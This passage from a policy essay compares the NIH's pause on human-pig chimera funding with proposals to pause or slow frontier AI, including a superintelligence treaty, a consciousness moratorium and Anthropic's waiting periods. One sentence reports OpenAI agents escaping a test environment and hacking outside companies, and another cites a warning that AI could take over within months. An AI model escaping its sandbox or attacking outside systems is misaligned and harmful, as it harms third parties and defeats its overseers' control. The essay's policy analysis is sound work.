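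Canada's experience suggests that withholding money can stop research when scientists have few other sources of funding. Canadian law allows researchers to put human cells into animal embryos, but the country's main research funders forbid it, "effectively blocking any such research", according to Koplin and Savulescu. During the NIH pause, American scientists could still turn to a state agency, rich foundations and the Army.

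The research continued during the pause, and its technical limits are severe. Some writers nonetheless blame the pause for the lack of human organs grown in pigs. VICE's *How Fear of Humanized Pigs Stalled One of Medicine’s Boldest Ideas* wrongly says that ethics, "not technical limits", halted the research. Nakauchi's attempts to put human cells into sheep embryos had largely failed by 2017, according to HeraldNet, even though he had money from California. Researchers in Lyon and Barcelona, where the NIH pause did not apply, had the same difficulty. *Apoptosis, G1 Phase Stall, and Premature Differentiation Account for Low Chimeric Competence* (Aksoy, Rognard and colleagues, 2020) traced it to human cells that died, stopped dividing or specialized too early inside the host embryo. Scientists at Inner Mongolia University were still testing ways around such problems in 2026, in *BCL2 Facilitates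 Naïve Pluripotency and an 8C‐Like State*.

Less evidence supports the idea that the NIH signaled a limit. Scientists do seem to observe one, since they end human-animal embryo experiments early. *Domesticated cynomolgus monkey embryonic stem cells* (2019), which reports the birth of pigs with some monkey cells, notes that ethical issues had kept others from following human-pig chimeras that far. But this restraint is older than the pause. Scientists who put human cells into mouse embryos in 2013 also killed the embryos early for ethical reasons, according to *Generation of donor organs in chimeric animals via blastocyst complementation*. And the Inner Mongolia team said it had followed Chinese law and the ISSCR's guidelines, and did not mention the NIH. The pause may have strengthened this norm, but it does not seem to have created it.

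The pause probably slowed American research on growing organs, though nobody can estimate by how much from public information. It did not stop the research, and biological obstacles may have held it back more than the NIH did.

### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the NIH's list of the applications it held. Researchers could use it to trace which applicants found other money, moved the work abroad or changed subject. Interviews could cover scientists who never applied. Public opinion surveys, such as the one of 1,058 US adults in *Public Support in the U.S. for Human‐Animal Chimera Research* (Kantor, 2017), cannot show which work stopped and which continued.

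A count of papers would help too, if it came with a good comparison. Chimeras made from monkey cells and pig embryos are suitable, because they also combine distantly related species but contain no human cells, so the pause never applied to them. If biology was the main obstacle, research on both kinds of chimera should have developed at a similar pace. If the pause mattered, American research with human cells should have fallen behind, and the pattern in other countries would help to show why:

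| Main effect of the pause | Human-cell research in the US, relative to monkey-pig research | Human-cell research in other countries | What scientists would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the research abroad | Falls behind | Grows faster | They found partners or jobs abroad |
| Slowed the research | Falls behind | Little change | They dropped projects for lack of money |
| Signaled a limit | Falls behind | Also falls behind | They or their funders abroad followed the NIH |
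| Very little | Keeps pace | Little change | Their experiments failed for biological reasons |

The comparison would be imperfect because human cells may be harder to work with than monkey cells, and there are probably few papers on either kind of chimera. It would also miss research that moved from the NIH to another American funder, because the papers would still come from the United States. Someone would have to compare the funders credited in papers from before and after September 2015 to find that research.

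## Using the case to judge proposals for pausing AI research

People who argue about pausing AI do not seem to have used the chimera pause as an example. They more often cite nuclear treaties or the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research prohibitions voluntarily. The Asilomar guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

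At Asilomar, scientists set the limits themselves. A government that paused AI research would probably be in a position more like the NIH's. It would impose the pause on researchers who objected, and would then have to decide when to end it.

### Why restraint is harder for AI

States and companies have given up promising technologies more often than people tend to remember. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. A weapon that nobody built leaves little trace, and in hindsight it can look as if it would never have worked, so people probably underestimate how often restraint happens. This is a reason to be slightly less pessimistic about pausing AI.

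Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Chimera research fits this description fairly well. A pig with a human pancreas earns nothing until surgeons can transplant the organ, the NIH dominates academic biomedical funding in the United States, and the idea of human-pig hybrids disgusts many people. By contrast, several AI companies compete with each other, and they sell each model while they build the next. If the NIH found it hard to run a pause well under these favorable conditions, a government should expect more trouble with AI.

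### The proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drafted a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments would prohibit the largest training runs, track AI chips and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

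The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the proposal that most resembles the chimera pause. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious AI or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that such systems might suffer and, like the NIH, worried about creating beings whose moral status nobody could judge with confidence.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development that AI itself increasingly carries out (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but they did not ask for a pause.

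Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed more specific measures. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the companies that train the most capable models. Under the main terms, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still considers a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

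| Proposal | How it would bind people | What would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chimera pause | Refusal of grants | One laboratory procedure | A new NIH policy, with no deadline |
| Scher and colleagues | A treaty and national laws | Large training runs; research toward superintelligence | Safety conditions, perhaps after decades |
| Metzinger | A global ban | Research that aims at or knowingly risks conscious AI | The year 2050, unless revised |
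| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Not specified |
| Amodei | A US law | Use of a new model to improve later ones; models the government blocks | 60 to 90 days for the wait, which an agency could lengthen |

### Who pays for the research

Academic biologists depend on NIH grants, but frontier AI developers get their money from customers and investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The National Science Foundation, which supports much of American academic computer science, has had a budget of around $9 billion a year in recent years for all the fields it funds.

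If federal grants supplied 2% of the money for some kind of AI research, withholding them would cut total funding by at most 2%, as in the earlier calculation for chimeras. The cut would be smaller if other funders replaced some of the money. A pause that worked only through grants would therefore hardly affect the training of frontier models. It would mainly affect universities, and if it also covered AI safety research, it could do more harm than good.

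Grants matter more for research that depends on ideas than for research that needs thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin their domestic restrictions with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Their treaty would also forbid governments from funding, hosting or teaching prohibited research. They particularly worry about new approaches to AI that a few researchers might develop on ordinary computers, because inspectors who watch data centers would miss them. A funder could discourage some of this work, but an AI researcher who loses a grant may be able to take a job at a company. Pablo Ross didn't obviously have that option when he wanted to put human cells into pig embryos.

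Funders could probably do more to carry out Metzinger's moratorium than any of the other proposals. Research intended to create conscious AI has no obvious product, so it may depend more on grants and donations. But funders could do little about a company that accidentally created a conscious system while trying to build a more useful one.

A government could extend a funder's reach by attaching conditions to existing grants, as the 2026 gain-of-function rules did, but this would not bind a company that takes no federal research money. The proposals by Amodei and by Scher and colleagues therefore both rely on law, and a government that wants to pause frontier AI will need powers that the NIH never used on chimera research.

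### What exactly would stop

Like the NIH, Scher and colleagues would define part of their pause by a procedure. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An inspector could apply the limit without predicting what the finished model would do.

This limit would become outdated in a way that the NIH's did not. The stage at which an embryo begins gastrulation doesn't change from year to year, but the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a developer could stay under the limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

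That part of the treaty takes much more judgment to apply. It covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and exempts work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. But a better way to train a diagnostic model may also work for every other model. An international body would have to decide such cases, and it would face the kind of disputes over predictions that officials have had about gain-of-function projects.

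Amodei's proposed power to block models has the same difficulty. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks contested decisions about which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government this power rather than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei's proposed waiting period should be easier to enforce, since it concerns what a developer does with a model, but someone would still have to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

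annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a version that an auditor could check. The developer would send the auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Training could continue in the meantime. If the rule also blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would still cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so it would reduce the arguments over capability without removing them.

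Metzinger's moratorium would be the hardest to apply. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so an official could not tell from a research plan whether the project risked creating it. The NIH avoided a similar problem by pausing funding for a procedure, but it is hard to name an equivalent in AI narrower than training large models in general. A ban on "knowingly" taking the risk also gives developers a reason not to find out whether their systems are conscious.

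### What would end a pause

The NIH set no end date and no test for lifting its pause. Metzinger proposed an end date for his moratorium but allowed that further research might justify ending it sooner or extending it. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement that set conditions instead of a date, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

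People can at least see from these conditions what would have to change, which they could not see from the NIH notice. But the statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more specific. They suggest waiting until researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They would also want strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and a consensus that the alignment methods will work for superintelligence. They leave the details open and think the halt might last decades.

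A pause without an end date can be the right choice. If officials do nothing, it continues, whereas a pause with an end date expires and research resumes. Letting the pause continue by default was a poor choice for experiments on early chimera embryos, which carried little risk. Scher and colleagues believe that a premature superintelligence could kill everyone, and on that view a pause that lasts too long is much better than one that expires early. Their treaty should not have an automatic end date, but it would benefit from fixed dates on which governments must review the evidence and publish a decision.

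Anthropic's recent pauses and delays end in different ways. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on improving future models, and this wait might grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

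The pause on releases is the most like the NIH's, since Parekh mentions no level that the detection systems must reach. The NIH lost nothing by waiting, so the danger was that its pause would go on too long, and an agency in that position needs someone to make it finish. Anthropic loses potential sales for as long as it holds a model back, so it has a strong reason to decide that the systems have improved enough. A company's voluntary pause therefore needs an outside judge to keep it from ending too early.

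A pause is also useful only if there is work to do during it. Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn enough from current models to make the extra time useful. The NIH planned useful work for its pause but did not finish that work.

### What ten months would mean in AI

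The NIH proposed a replacement for its pause 316 days, or about 10.4 months, after the pause began. In November 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

At that rate, the length of tasks models can handle would double about 2.9 times (10.4 ÷ 3.6) during a review as long as the NIH's, a roughly sevenfold increase. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. By the end of the review, they would be handling tasks of roughly 200 hours, or five working weeks, and officials would be proposing rules based on models far behind the best.

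*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause and said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, a review as long as the NIH's could use up all the time available.

The sevenfold figure assumes that developers carry on as before, but a pause that required them to stop would slow the trend. The calculation is therefore an argument against reviewing first and acting later, or against withholding government grants while companies continue, but not against halting training during the review.

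Weaker measures fall in between. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that Anthropic's 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because companies would keep doing research with their best deployed model, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

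Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are less independent than they look, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain less than half the time that the NIH needed to write a proposal. It would also fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

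### Rivals outside the pause

Scientists who didn't depend on NIH funding continued to make chimeras, and AI developers not covered by a pause would presumably keep working too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. By these estimates, the United States would lose its entire lead if it paused alone for as long as the NIH's first review took.

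Companies face the same problem with each other. "Pacing the Frontier" says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies do sometimes pause briefly. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A longer slowdown probably needs rivals to agree. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on one. But Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

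Supporters of slowing down disagree about China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years longer than the American lead will last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

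Lifland's position fits the evidence better if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether. A chimera pause that halves the number of experiments achieves half of what its supporters wanted. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everyone. A pause that left out one capable developer might delay the danger but would not remove it. It would matter little whether the pause had driven the work abroad or the rival would have done it anyway, though that distinction was important in judging the NIH.

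### Regulatory capture and permanent pauses

Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because a law that slows every frontier developer could help leaders such as Anthropic stay ahead. But the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, Parekh writes, so most smaller competitors would be exempt. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to want.

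The people with a stake in chimera research opposed the pause, while some of those with a stake in AI research are asking for limits. Their interest does not show that either group is wrong, but it does mean that they should not apply the rules themselves. The Christian Legal Society had this worry about the NIH's steering committee. Amodei's plan partly avoids the problem, because government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.

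Another objection is that a temporary pause on AI would become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run, that a pause would scare investors away, and that the industry would struggle to restart. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

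The NIH case offers some support, since the pause has lasted eleven years even though the agency proposed lifting it ten months in. But it lasted largely because so few people pressed the agency to finish. AI companies and their investors would press a government from the first day to end a pause. Investors may also be less nervous than wolajacy fears. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day waiting period, according to Parekh, although such a short wait is a very mild test.

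The objection is stronger against a halt that lasts for decades. Frontier developers might close or turn to other products, and their researchers would retire or change fields. The group that wanted to restart research could become as small and easy to ignore as the scientists who wanted NIH money for chimeras. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk somewhat by letting companies keep running existing models and build AI for particular uses, so an AI industry would survive the halt. They accept the remaining risk because they think a halt that lasts too long is far less dangerous than one that ends too soon.
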